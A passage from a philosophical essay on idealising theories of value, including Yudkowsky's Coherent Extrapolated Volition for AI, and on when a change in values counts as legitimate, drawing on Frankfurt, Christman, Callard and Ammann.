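We could also idealise the later self and consult $C(V_1)$. The two selves' disagreement disappears if better conditions would bring them to the same view, but otherwise it continues between their idealised versions. A better-informed Gandhi would foresee that the pills would make him a murderer and refuse the first one, but that murderer might learn every fact and still be glad he took them. Arbital's answer is to start from the mind a person has now. On this view, a pill that made you want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, because "right" refers to what your present mind, not the altered one, would conclude under better conditions.

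Moral realists think that some things are right regardless of what anyone would think of them, but they can treat what we would value under better conditions as evidence of what is right. Idealising theorists usually hold that a thing is valuable because we would value it under those conditions.

### Three versions of the idea

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and homesick and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines a Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. For Railton, a person's good is what his fully informed self would want his actual self to want. Railton judges right and wrong from a social point of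 view that counts everyone's interests equally.

David Lewis's version concerns values in general. His *Dispositional theories of value* (reprinted online in 2009) holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug desires it but doesn't value it. Conditions are ideal when we are as fully acquainted with the thing as imagination allows, and "we" means the speaker and people with similar dispositions. On this definition, Goetz was nearly right about the admirers of Sparta. They want to desire courage more, so they already value it, provided that imagining Spartan life in detail wouldn't put them off.

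Michael Smith started from a puzzle set out in his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). Moral judgements seem to express beliefs, but they also seem to motivate the people who make them. Motivation requires desire, and a belief about how things are doesn't seem to guarantee any desire. Railton denies that moral judgements necessarily motivate, and credits moral education with making many people want to do what they think is right. Smith accepts the connection but says it can fail when someone is irrational, for example through despair or exhaustion. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that we have a reason to do something if we would want ourselves to do it, in our actual circumstances, if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates well, which includes making her desires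 fit together.

| | What the idealised person is asked | Better conditions | If idealised people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railton | What should my actual self want? | Full, vivid information and no errors of reasoning | Different things are good for different people |
| Lewis | What do I desire to desire? | The fullest imaginative acquaintance | Values are relative to groups |
| Smith | What should I do in my actual circumstances? | True beliefs and correct deliberation | There are no such reasons for anyone |

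Smith's last entry follows from his claim that when we talk about reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would end up with the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. Suppose the people in a valley give up blood feuds, and every villager would approve if fully informed, except those from one proud clan. Railton can say that the change was good for most villagers and bad for the clan. Lewis can call it an improvement by the standards of people like us. Smith would have to show that the clan was mistaken, or stop saying that anyone had a reason, in his sense, to give up the feuds.

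### Yudkowsky's eight clauses

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky idealised all of humanity at once. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he asked what an extremely powerful AI should do if its programmers could give it any goal. He distrusted lists of moral principles, because the programmers might choose the wrong ones and leave humanity stuck with them. He proposed that the AI work out what people would want under better conditions and act where they would agree. (He also warned that his thinking was still changing, and that part of the essay had gone out of date within two days.)

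Yudkowsky uses *volition* to mean what someone wants, which can differ from what they choose. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his decision is A and his volition is B. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is what humanity would wish for if we "knew more" and "thought faster". In Fred's case, knowing more would mean knowing which box holds the diamond. Yudkowsky illustrates thinking faster with someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find a simpler way after another week's thought.

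Coherent extrapolated volition is also our wish if we "were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and justifies it by saying that Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at having wanted Steve dead, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. The next condition is that we "had grown up farther together". People form their values through contact with others, so the AI should model how they would influence each other, not what each would conclude alone.

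The AI combines the results according to two clauses. It should act "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", and leave options open where humanity's development depends on decisions people haven't made yet. It should also act where our wishes "cohere rather than interfere". A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote.

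The seventh clause, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", makes people's preferences about value change part of the procedure. Your volition should take into account only the desires and traits you would want it to. The AI therefore determines whether Fred wants his hatred to count before working out what he wants. Christiano could use the same clause to exclude any version of himself that an antagonist had shaped.

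This looks circular, because Fred's better self is supposed to decide what counts as Fred's better self. Yudkowsky replies that the AI must ask the questions in order. "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier," but you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then what definition that wiser self would choose. The programmers supply the first conditions, $C_0$. Each later set, $C_{n+1}$, is the one the person would choose under $C_n$, until, with luck, the choice stops changing. Different starting conditions might lead to different final ones, which Yudkowsky accepts as long as the results are good to live with.

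The final clause, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself. If people under better conditions wouldn't want an AI to act on their volitions, it should turn into something they do want, or shut down.

### Why the idealised selves forbid more easily than they command

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas is spread out.
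- *Muddle* is inconsistency. If you wouldn't want a banana after getting one, but would complain if you didn't get one, your volition is muddled.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self. At a short distance you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. At a medium distance you would need a long education first. At a long distance you would find the volition incomprehensible.

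All three should weaken a command from the idealised selves faster than they weaken a prohibition. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have.

Wrongly forbidding a future closes off less than wrongly commanding one. If humanity has a hundred possible futures and the idealised selves wrongly forbid one, ninety-nine remain, whereas wrongly commanding one rules out all the others. This holds only when the prohibition is narrow, since forbidding ninety-nine futures amounts to commanding the hundredth. Yudkowsky therefore asks for more agreement on decisions that would close off more of the future. He later treated these rules as only possible features of a good society,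 because a built-in need for broad agreement might make the starting rules too hard to replace.

Yudkowsky is stricter about what humans may do to each other. A helpful friend should extrapolate Fred's wishes only as far as Fred would readily agree, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred himself protests. But if an AI had to stay within the same limit, people's present views would block a great deal of change. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Medium-distance extrapolation could approve a change that would horrify the actual people of the time. This makes it useful for judging moral change, but it is also a reason to hesitate before letting anybody act on it.

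### Why this isn't a forecast

CEV describes what people would value under conditions that may never exist, so it isn't a prediction of what they will come to value. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, asking an AI to predict the opinions of people a thousand years from now would be a mistake. The AI's own actions would affect those opinions, and without the AI, people might accidentally bliss themselves out while trying to modify their brains, ending up perfectly content without having learned anything.

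The article asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the ones to program such an AI. If they had written in their own values, they might have committed humanity to glorious deaths in battle. If they had told the AI to follow whatever people later came to believe, they would have committed it to any successful propaganda. The article instead counts a change of values as progress if it would come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. (Some philosophers want humanity actually to spend a long period on such reflection, which would be a real event rather than a hypothetical one.)

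### Whether the conditions matter to the person

A monk might accept that he would want a life of pleasure if he knew vividly what every pleasure was like. This may not matter to him, because he became a monk partly to avoid becoming someone who wants that life. It is unclear why the preferences he would have with that knowledge should determine what is good for him.

In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Connie Rosati answers with a two-tier condition. Something can be good for a person only if she would care about it, on behalf of her actual self, under some set of conditions $C$. The second tier requires that, under *ordinary optimal conditions*, she would care about what she would want for herself under $C$. Conditions are ordinarily optimal when she is awake, calm and thinking rationally, isn't drugged or hypnotised, and isn't overlooking information she could easily get.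 The second tier protects the monk if, after calmly thinking it over, he still doesn't care about what he would want for himself under $C$.

Rosati's condition and Yudkowsky's seventh clause both let people's own attitudes limit how we may idealise them. Rosati gives the decision to someone recognisably like the actual person, and her condition is only necessary, so it can rule things out but can't establish that anything is good. Yudkowsky also starts from the actual person, but he lets each improved self choose the next set of conditions, so the final decision may fall to someone the monk would not have trusted. CEV can therefore correct deeper mistakes, but with a greater risk of departing from what the actual person cares about.

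Rosati's condition has a problem with someone raised in a closed sect who calmly says that he doesn't care what he would think after reading outsiders' books. By her test, what he would want after reading them has no bearing on what is good for him. One could reply that he has overlooked information he could easily get, but then whether those wants count depends on how strictly his sect restricts access to the books.

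### Whether one mind can compare every life

Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) describes the ideal of full information about one's possible lives as a bird's-eye view that takes in all the standpoints a person would have in those lives, religious and secular. Rosati doubts that anyone could have such a view. Some of the traits that let a person appreciate a life of faith may prevent her from appreciating a life of doubt, and someone with all the traits needed to appreciate every life would no longer be the person whose good we wanted to know about.

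David Sobel made a related objection in 1994. Not knowing what other lives are available may be part of what it is like to grow up Amish. An adviser who has lived through all the alternatives can't experience that life as the Amish person does. Making her forget each life before the next would solve this, but she would eventually have to remember them all to compare them, and her memories might mislead her. Sobel also worried that an idealised adviser might find her ordinary self's life so dismal compared with her own that she would wish that self dead.

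Railton's wording helps with the last worry, because the adviser must say what she wants for her actual self in that self's circumstances, not whether she would enjoy being in them. A reader's comment on Arbital suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills the actual person could gain with enough time and resources. She would then see her original self as misinformed rather than hopeless.

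We rarely need to compare every life. To judge whether a society should go from $V_0$ to $V_1$, the adviser has to understand only two value systems, and people who have lived under both can help her. This reply is good when such people exist, but weaker for a change that nobody has yet undergone. Comparing two value systems at a time also brings back von Weizsäcker's circle of approved steps.

### Why idealise at all?

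In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why a theory of value should appeal to what people would want under better conditions instead of what they actually want. When we want to know the time, we trust an observer with a good watch and a clear view of it, because her opinion is more likely to match the actual time. Realists, who think value is independent of our responses, can defend idealisation in the same way. But if our responses are what make things valuable, a better-informed person isn't closer to an independent truth. A theorist who holds this view and idealises because people's actual desires give the wrong results seems to have added the idealisation only to avoid those results.

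One reply is that what people want already goes beyond what they ask for. Fred wants the diamond and names box A only by mistake, so correcting him serves a desire he already has. This answers Enoch when people are mistaken about means, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that idealising theorists want to do much more, including in cases where people need not be wrong about how to get what they want. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would drop it if she realised that she took it up to impress a friend. Denny would rather buy a grand piano than pay to save several lives, but would change his mind if he pictured those lives vividly.

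A reply that also covers Betty and Denny is that many people *want* these kinds of correction. If Betty doesn't want to choose her causes out of vanity, discounting the passion that came from vanity respects a preference she already has. On this view, idealisation gets its authority from people's preferences about how their values should change, which is why Rosati's second tier and Yudkowsky's seventh clause are more than technical repairs. The reply doesn't cover someone who, on calm reflection, is content to choose her causes out of vanity, because she has no such preference for us to respect.

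### Carlsmith's three difficulties

Carlsmith is sympathetic to idealising theories, but he doubts that they can provide an authoritative standard. The first difficulty he raises is circularity. We have to specify the better conditions, and full information alone won't settle how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition, or one cherished value against another. If we settle this by a person's actual attitudes, they may conflict or be mistaken. If we use her idealised attitudes, we need to know which idealisation to use, just as a group that can't agree on a voting system can't settle the matter by voting under the best one.

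Yudkowsky's ordered steps avoid the circle by starting with conditions that few people would dispute, such as more sleep or better information. Each slightly improved self can then choose the next improvement. But everyone also approved of each step in the earlier chain from system 0 to system 4. Yudkowsky's early steps are probably safe, because almost anyone would rather decide a hard question rested than exhausted. With each further step, the improved self's approval gives less assurance.

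The second difficulty is indeterminacy. The order in which people read books, meet friends and have experiences may affect where they end up, even if they eventually do it all. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears of its effect must decide whether reading it would count as reflection or brainwashing. He also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who urges him to fill the world with intricate mirrored machines whose point he can't see. More information won't settle whether this being has discovered something precious or lost touch with what Carlsmith cares about, because information helped to produce the being.

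Carlsmith replies that we can tolerate some vagueness here. We can't say exactly how much hair a man must lose to be bald, but bald men exist. Similarly, Carlsmith's possible idealised selves might disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks or torturing cats. If he is tempted to do either, their near-unanimity gives him good reason to think it would be a mistake.

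The third difficulty, passivity, is the most serious for anybody who hopes that idealisation will settle every question. Suppose someone believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. Her rule can no longer guide her, because it now amounts to doing whatever she would do anyway. She has to choose without a better-informed version of herself to consult.

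Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their values, and must do so as they go rather than only at the end. An idealised self is an adviser that a person may listen to or dismiss. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* novels. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

This seems right about the authority of hypothetical selves. But as Carlsmith acknowledges, if no standard governs the creative choices, it is hard to say how they differ from arbitrary ones. Part of the answer may be that most of a person's values stay in place while she makes such a choice. The friend rejects Voldemort because he cares about other people, and that care isn't arbitrary to him. On this view, endorsement under better conditions is strong evidence about what to do, but it doesn't define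 a good change.

### Whether reflection would converge

Many of these problems would matter less if everybody's idealised selves agreed, and Yudkowsky gives several reasons to hope they would. Some disagreements rest on facts, poor reasoning, or impulses that people wish they didn't have. For example, any part of the disagreement over same-sex marriage that rests on false beliefs would disappear among idealised selves. Yudkowsky also suggests that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side hates the other, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone add up.

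But people can also disagree because they love the same thing. Two peoples may revere the same hill for different reasons, and each may want it for themselves while wishing the other well. An informed traditionalist and an informed liberal might agree on every fact about marriage and still give different weights to custom and freedom. We can't test whether people would agree if they were fully informed and had considered everything. Actual reflection is weak evidence because people start with different upbringings and stop long before they have considered everything. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Andy Egan calls nonconvergence a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's (Egan, 2012).

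Yudkowsky treats a failure to converge as a possible result, not something the AI should correct. The AI should act on whatever people coherently want, if anything, and leave the rest alone. Arbital gives the example of people who all want to avoid being killed by a runaway AI but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the deaths and let people order their own pizza. This works less well when leaving something alone favours one side. If half of the idealised population considers eating meat a grave wrong and the other half considers it harmless, doing nothing lets meat-eating continue.

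Weighting preferences by their strength would help a committed minority. If most people care little about whether animals suffer, a few who care a great deal could protect them. But it can help cruel minorities too. In a note from 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one form of bargaining, in which everyone knows that if talks fail, a randomly chosen person will rule the world. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, that hell is worth −100 to the others, and that the best future is worth +1. If talks fail, the others can expect

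$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01.$$

They would do better to accept a future worth nothing to them, so the 1% could demand everything in return for not creating hell.

Arbital considers a worse case, in which 90% of people, however well informed, would happily allow the mistreatment of artificial minds as long as they kept their own rights. It suggests letting the idealised selves of the AI's builders accept or reject humanity's verdict as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's idealised judgement that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If that failed too, the AI would shut down. The remedy is sensible, but it gives the builders a veto, and CEV was supposed to avoid privileging their values.

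If people's idealised values would not converge, it also matters whose values we idealise. Arbital proposes idealising those of everyone now alive. A reader replies that others could argue for including everyone who has ever lived, or the people of future generations, or for giving more weight to those with more influence now. Unless these options would all lead to the same conclusions, whoever chooses between them partly decides the result.

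So the claim that we would approve of a change if we knew more may be true of nearly everyone for some changes and of only some people for others. If idealised people would nearly all approve of a change, as they might of ending a cruelty that rests on false beliefs, those who resist it have a reason to doubt their resistance. If idealised people would remain divided, a campaigner who claims to speak for everyone's better-informed self speaks for only some of them, and her opponents could truthfully claim to speak for others.

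## How a change comes about, and why that matters

People who would never agree on which values their society should end up with may still agree on how its values should change. A campaigner and her opponents would both object if the other side won by drugging the water supply. On this view, we should endorse or reject the process that leads from one value system to the next. A *legitimate change* is one that comes about through an acceptable process, whatever values result.

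Philosophers have discussed what makes a process of change acceptable mostly in their work on personal autonomy, which means living by desires and values that are in some sense one's own. Some looked only at a person's present desires to tell whether they were her own, while others thought we also have to know how she came to have them.

### Desires about desires

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people differ from other animals in having desires about their own desires. Course notes from Pomona College describe his example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor wants to feel a desire for the drug, but he doesn't want to take it. His is a *second-order desire*, a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt was more interested in *second-order volitions*, which are desires for a particular desire to move us to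 act. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to be moved by his desire to stop. When he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. A willing addict has the same craving and is delighted with it. A wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires moves him to act.

This suggests that a new value is a person's own if she wants it to move her. But Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why the higher desire should have any authority over the lower one. Second-order volitions are only more desires, so adding them to a conflict doesn't show which desire represents what the person herself wants. She might not care which of her second-order desires wins, and the same could be true at any higher order. Frankfurt had said that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. Watson replied that this is arbitrary if it only means refusing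 to consider higher-order desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later appealed to a person's "satisfaction" with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance when they move her.

Watson's view rests on the difference between desiring something and valuing it. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath without thinking there is anything to be said for it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as defining a good life. People usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which desires they would like to have, and their desires about desires follow from the answer. The distinction also applies to what we learn from our society. A man brought up to shun divorce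 may still recoil from it when he sees no justification for staying married. Watson thinks this aversion is no more the man's judgement than hunger is. People can therefore keep reacting in line with their society's old values after they have stopped holding them.

### Why the finished person can't settle the question

Frankfurt and Watson both examine the person as she is now. A sect could isolate and drug a recruit until she wants to obey its leader. If it did nothing more, her new desire might horrify her, as the unwilling addict's craving horrifies him. But the sect could also change what she thinks about obedience, until she wants to be moved by her desire to obey, feels no restlessness, and can calmly explain why she thinks a good life is an obedient one. She would then pass both of Frankfurt's tests. She would also pass Watson's unless she was deceiving herself, and her present state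 of mind might not reveal that she was.

*Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman 1991) makes a similar point against philosophers who look for harmony among a person's desires and principles. Conditioning can give someone a coherent set of desires that comes entirely from her manipulators. Requiring coherence over her whole life doesn't help, because she may go on developing her life in the direction they set. Robert Young had suggested making people aware of how they came by a desire and seeing whether they still identify with it. Christman answers that strong enough conditioning could make them identify with it even then.

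A person's desires and second-order volitions can also come to agree without a manipulator. *It's Easy Being Free* points out that when the two conflict, she can revise the volitions instead of the desires, and that people readily change how they see themselves in such conflicts. This may even be rational. But it means the unwilling addict can pass Frankfurt's test by giving up his wish to stop, which is much easier than giving up the drug. Retrospective endorsement has the same weakness, since people can come to endorse a change by revising their volitions to fit it.

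### Sour grapes and planned contentment

The political theorist Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an *adaptive preference* in the philosophers' sense, not von Weizsäcker's. Elster contrasts this unconscious adjustment with *character planning*, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended.

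Suppose two women live in a country that bars women from its universities. One gradually loses interest in studying and never notices that the ban had anything to do with it. The other grieves over the ban, decides not to spend her life grieving, and sets out to become absorbed in furniture-making. Both now say they would rather work in a workshop than study at a university. Both may be entirely satisfied with that preference, but only the second woman had any say in the change. Elster thought that the difference would often be visible too, because someone who adapts unconsciously tends to belittle what she can't have, whereas a character planner tends to find more to like in what she can have.

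Should a government discount adaptive preferences? In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. A planner who relied only on their complaints would have left them as they were. But in 2009 the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes warned against treating disabled people's contentment in the same way. Many say they are happy with their lives, and an observer who dismisses this as adaptation has to assume beforehand that disability makes a life worse.

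Barnes's warning applies more widely, because everyone's preferences adjust to what is possible. Most people are content without wings, and nobody thinks they are fooling themselves. An unconscious origin makes a preference weaker evidence that someone's situation is good for her, but it doesn't show the preference is mistaken or that others may override it. Often a government can supply what is missing and see what people do. If it opens the universities and the first woman still prefers her workshop, lack of choice no longer explains her preference (though long habit might). If it pipes water to the village, people can still choose not to drink it. This approach fails when people can't try the alternative and then go back, as with the deaf baby whose parents must decide about an implant.

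### Would she have resisted?

Christman's answer to the manipulated recruit is to ask about the history of her desire. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats accounts like his as one of two replies to Watson's regress, the other being to say more about the structure of the person's will. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's conditions in full. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets all of them:

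- *No resistance.* She paid attention to how the desire was developing and didn't resist it, or she wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
- *No interference with reflection.* Her lack of resistance isn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- *Minimal rationality.* Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Frankfurt requires a person to approve of her desire, but Christman requires only that she not resist it. For the many desires that people develop without noticing, he considers whether they would have objected if they had noticed. A man who loves his grandmother's cooking has probably never thought about how he came to love it, but he wouldn't have objected if he had. The woman who lost interest in studying might well have protested if she had noticed what the ban was doing to her, in which case her preference fails Christman's test. The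 furniture-maker did notice the change and carried on, which meets the requirement not to resist.

The cult recruit shows why the condition about interference is necessary. She may not have resisted, but drugs and exhaustion explain why. The rationality condition is much weaker than Railton and Smith's requirement of full information. Christman requires that preferences don't run in circles and that beliefs don't obviously contradict each other, but the beliefs don't have to be true. He argues that if autonomy depended on having objectively good reasons, it would have little to do with people's own judgements. Mele notes that the condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed, so someone could acquire a desire sensibly and go on holding it irrationally. Christman told him in correspondence that he would like to require minimal rationality in the present as well.

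This test doesn't make any technique illegitimate in itself. Christman says that for any process a critic claims destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way. A smoker who hires a hypnotist to put her off cigarettes passes the test, but she wouldn't pass if a hypnotist did the same thing to her secretly and she would have objected.

It is harder to say how much of the process she has to consider. Alexander's Gandhi would refuse the whole series of pills, but he may not resist any single pill. Christman writes of resisting the *development* of a desire, which suggests looking at the whole process. But a gradual change in a person's values may have no obvious beginning, and her answer can depend on which earlier self we ask.

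### Working towards a value you can't yet see

Christman's question suits changes that happen to people, but people also set out to change themselves. *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) describes two ways of doing this. Callard was a vegetarian until she visited relatives in Hungary and decided that refusing their food made her a bad guest. She taught herself to eat meat, and even to enjoy it, because she already valued hospitality. She calls this *self-cultivation*. When she entered a doctoral programme in classics, by contrast, she could see something good in a classicist's life but couldn't have said what, beyond hoping for "a fulfilling life". She translated thousands of pages, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, all to find out what was valuable about that life. Callard calls this *aspiration*.

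Someone who aspires to a new value seems to lack a suitable reason for doing so. If Callard studied Greek because of what she already valued, she was only cultivating herself. If she did it for the sake of a value she didn't yet have, it's unclear how that value could have moved her. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she answers that people can act on a *proleptic* reason, one that anticipates a value they know they don't yet properly appreciate. Katsafanas illustrates this in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (2019) with Callard's example of two students in a music class. One wants only a good grade. The other also wants a good grade, and may have to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would reject any way of getting the grade that didn't help her appreciate music. Her reason has "two faces", one reflecting what appeals to her now and the other what would move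 the person she is trying to become.

Katsafanas doubts that we need a special kind of reason here. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge, so he kept at it until he loved running itself. He had ordinary reasons throughout, and they changed as he got fitter and noticed more. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants have no real desire for what they pursue, only intellectual respect for it. Both objections are to her theory of reasons. Katsafanas has "no doubt whatsoever" that people sometimes aim at acquiring new values, and his running seems as good an example of this as Callard's example of learning Greek.

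This matters for endorsement because an aspirant can't approve of the result in detail beforehand, yet the change is her own work. She had some reason to begin and could respond to what she found along the way. The same may be true of many people who become parents. In *Aspiration*, Thomason describes how they imagine parenthood, watch children and try to learn what it would be like, so they reach "let's go for it" in the middle of a longer process. Paul's would-be mother therefore needn't move from one set of values to another in complete ignorance.

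An aspirant usually has help, though. Katsafanas observes that Callard's examples are all conventional, and that the aspirants in them have teachers and role models who already hold the value. Someone who aspires to a value that nobody yet holds has no such models, and neither does a whole society in that position.

### Daniel, Elsa and Finley

Nora Ammann, who works on value change with AI systems in mind, has proposed a test of how a change in values comes about, which applies whether or not the person sought the change. She borrows the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes how an institution works, not whether its decisions are good. She describes three people who all end up loving jazz, so that the result doesn't affect the argument.

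Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks and goes to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses psychological pressure and mind-altering substances to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a video site's recommender system, which picks what each user sees, starts showing Finley videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz.

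Ammann thinks most people will find Daniel's change acceptable and Elsa's not, although the result is the same. She attributes the difference to how far each determined the process and how easily each could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but its methods then exploited her psychology. Finley's case falls somewhere in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but they had no inkling of their own to follow. The company built its system largely to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees and presents her account as a starting point.

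People need to be able to correct course while a change is under way, not only afterwards. Once Elsa loves jazz, the cult could unlock the doors and she would stay. Daniel doesn't want to go back either. But for weeks he was still partly the man who fell asleep, and he could have decided that jazz had nothing to offer him. The cult's methods were meant to stop Elsa from deciding anything of the kind. So a process has to leave people able to *want* to stop, as well as able to stop if they want to, while their old values still have some influence. A process that works instantly gives them no time to do this.

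Everyone might also correct course at every stage and still drift. The woman who moved one system at a time from 0 to 4 could have turned back at any point, so by Ammann's criteria her change looks legitimate. A fair process protects people from being pushed into changing, but they may still end up somewhere they wouldn't have chosen.

### Medication, conversion and propaganda

Jazz is a convenient example because little hangs on it. The tests become harder to apply when the change is serious.

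Suppose a woman is so depressed that she no longer cares about her work or her friends. She takes an antidepressant and begins to care again. The drug doesn't give her a reason to care, and in that respect it resembles what the cult did to Elsa. But she took it because she wished she still cared, which makes it self-cultivation in Callard's sense, and she can normally stop taking it. She also passes Christman's test. He says that someone who needs therapy before she can reflect on her motives needs it to be autonomous, and the same could be said of a pill.

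Treatment against a patient's will is a harder case. A man in a manic episode says he has never felt better, fights off the doctors who want to medicate him, and thanks them a month later. He plainly resisted, so he fails Christman's conditions as Mele quotes them. Christman discounts a *lack* of resistance caused by impaired reflection, but his conditions don't mention resistance with the same cause. It seems natural to discount both and ask what the man would have said in a clearer state, but this gives great power to whoever decides that a patient's reflection is impaired. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and treated their dissent as a symptom.

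Religious conversions range from Daniel's kind of change to Elsa's. Someone who attends services for a year, unsure what she is looking for but fairly sure there is something to find, is an aspirant. Saint Paul, by contrast, was on his way to arrest Christians when a light threw him to the ground. He didn't choose the process and couldn't have paused it halfway. If a human being had arranged the light, we would call it manipulation. Believers can reply that Paul's experience gave him evidence, and that evidence can legitimately change someone's mind however suddenly it arrives. But then the legitimacy of his change depends partly on whether what he learned was true, and a test of process was supposed to let us judge legitimacy without settling that question.

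Pascal advised sceptics who wanted to believe to act as though they already did, by taking holy water and having masses said. He expected belief to follow as their critical habits weakened. This is a puzzle for Christman because such a sceptic chooses the process knowingly, like the smoker with her hypnotist, but part of what he chooses is to reflect less. His decision to begin can be autonomous, but under Ammann's criteria we would also check whether he could still change his mind six months later. The criteria also apply to a church that doesn't interfere with its members' thinking but forbids their families to speak to anyone who leaves.

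Suppose a government correctly believes that a common way of treating animals is wrong. It fakes films of animals suffering, shows them in every school and bans replies. Most people come to share the government's view. They would have agreed with it if they had been better informed, so the change has idealised endorsement. But many of them would have resisted if they had known how the government was persuading them, and the ban kept them from hearing arguments that could have changed their minds back. The change is therefore illegitimate by the tests of process.

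The truth of the view doesn't excuse the method, because the citizens hold it for reasons that don't support it. They can't tell where it stops applying, and they would have accepted a false view just as readily from the same films. The government could put some of this right by admitting the fraud, showing genuine footage and lifting the ban. If people then kept the view because of the real evidence, they would have a sound basis for it. But, as Christman's answer to Young suggests, years of conditioning might keep the view in place whatever the evidence. The fakes are objectionable because they mislead, not because they stir people's feelings, since genuine footage may be just as harrowing.

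### Whether a test of process is neutral

These tests are supposed to apply whatever values result, but a critic can say that they rest on unstated values. Anyone who prefers changes that people reflect on and can reverse is valuing reflection and reversibility. A devout community may think that doubting is a sin and that a vow is admirable because nobody can take it back.

Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes *procedural* independence, which concerns how people form and assess their desires, from *substantive* independence, which rules out living under severe constraint by others. If autonomy requires substantive independence, a nun who freely vows obedience isn't autonomous, and the word applies only to ways of life that certain people find acceptable. Christman requires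 only procedural independence, so the nun can count as autonomous. So can someone who wants a guru to shape her values, as long as she formed that desire autonomously.

The critic is right that procedural independence isn't neutral. Its defenders do better to admit this and argue that people with very different values have reason to accept it. If a liberal and a traditionalist both rule out hypnosis, each loses a way to spread their values but is protected from the other's use of it, and neither knows who would be better at using it in thirty years. This argument won't persuade a group that is sure of staying in power, or people who think that saving souls matters more than any risk to themselves. But it gives most people a reason to agree on how values may be changed, even while they disagree about which values are right.

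### Whether ordinary upbringing passes

To pass the tests, the guru's follower must have formed her desire for a guru autonomously, along with any desire that led to it. If we trace these desires back far enough, we reach a small child who didn't choose anything. Parents teach children to share and tell the truth long before the children can assess the lessons. A four-year-old learning to share often resists with all her strength, and she has no settled values with which to direct the process. Taken literally, the tests would make nearly everybody's values illegitimate.

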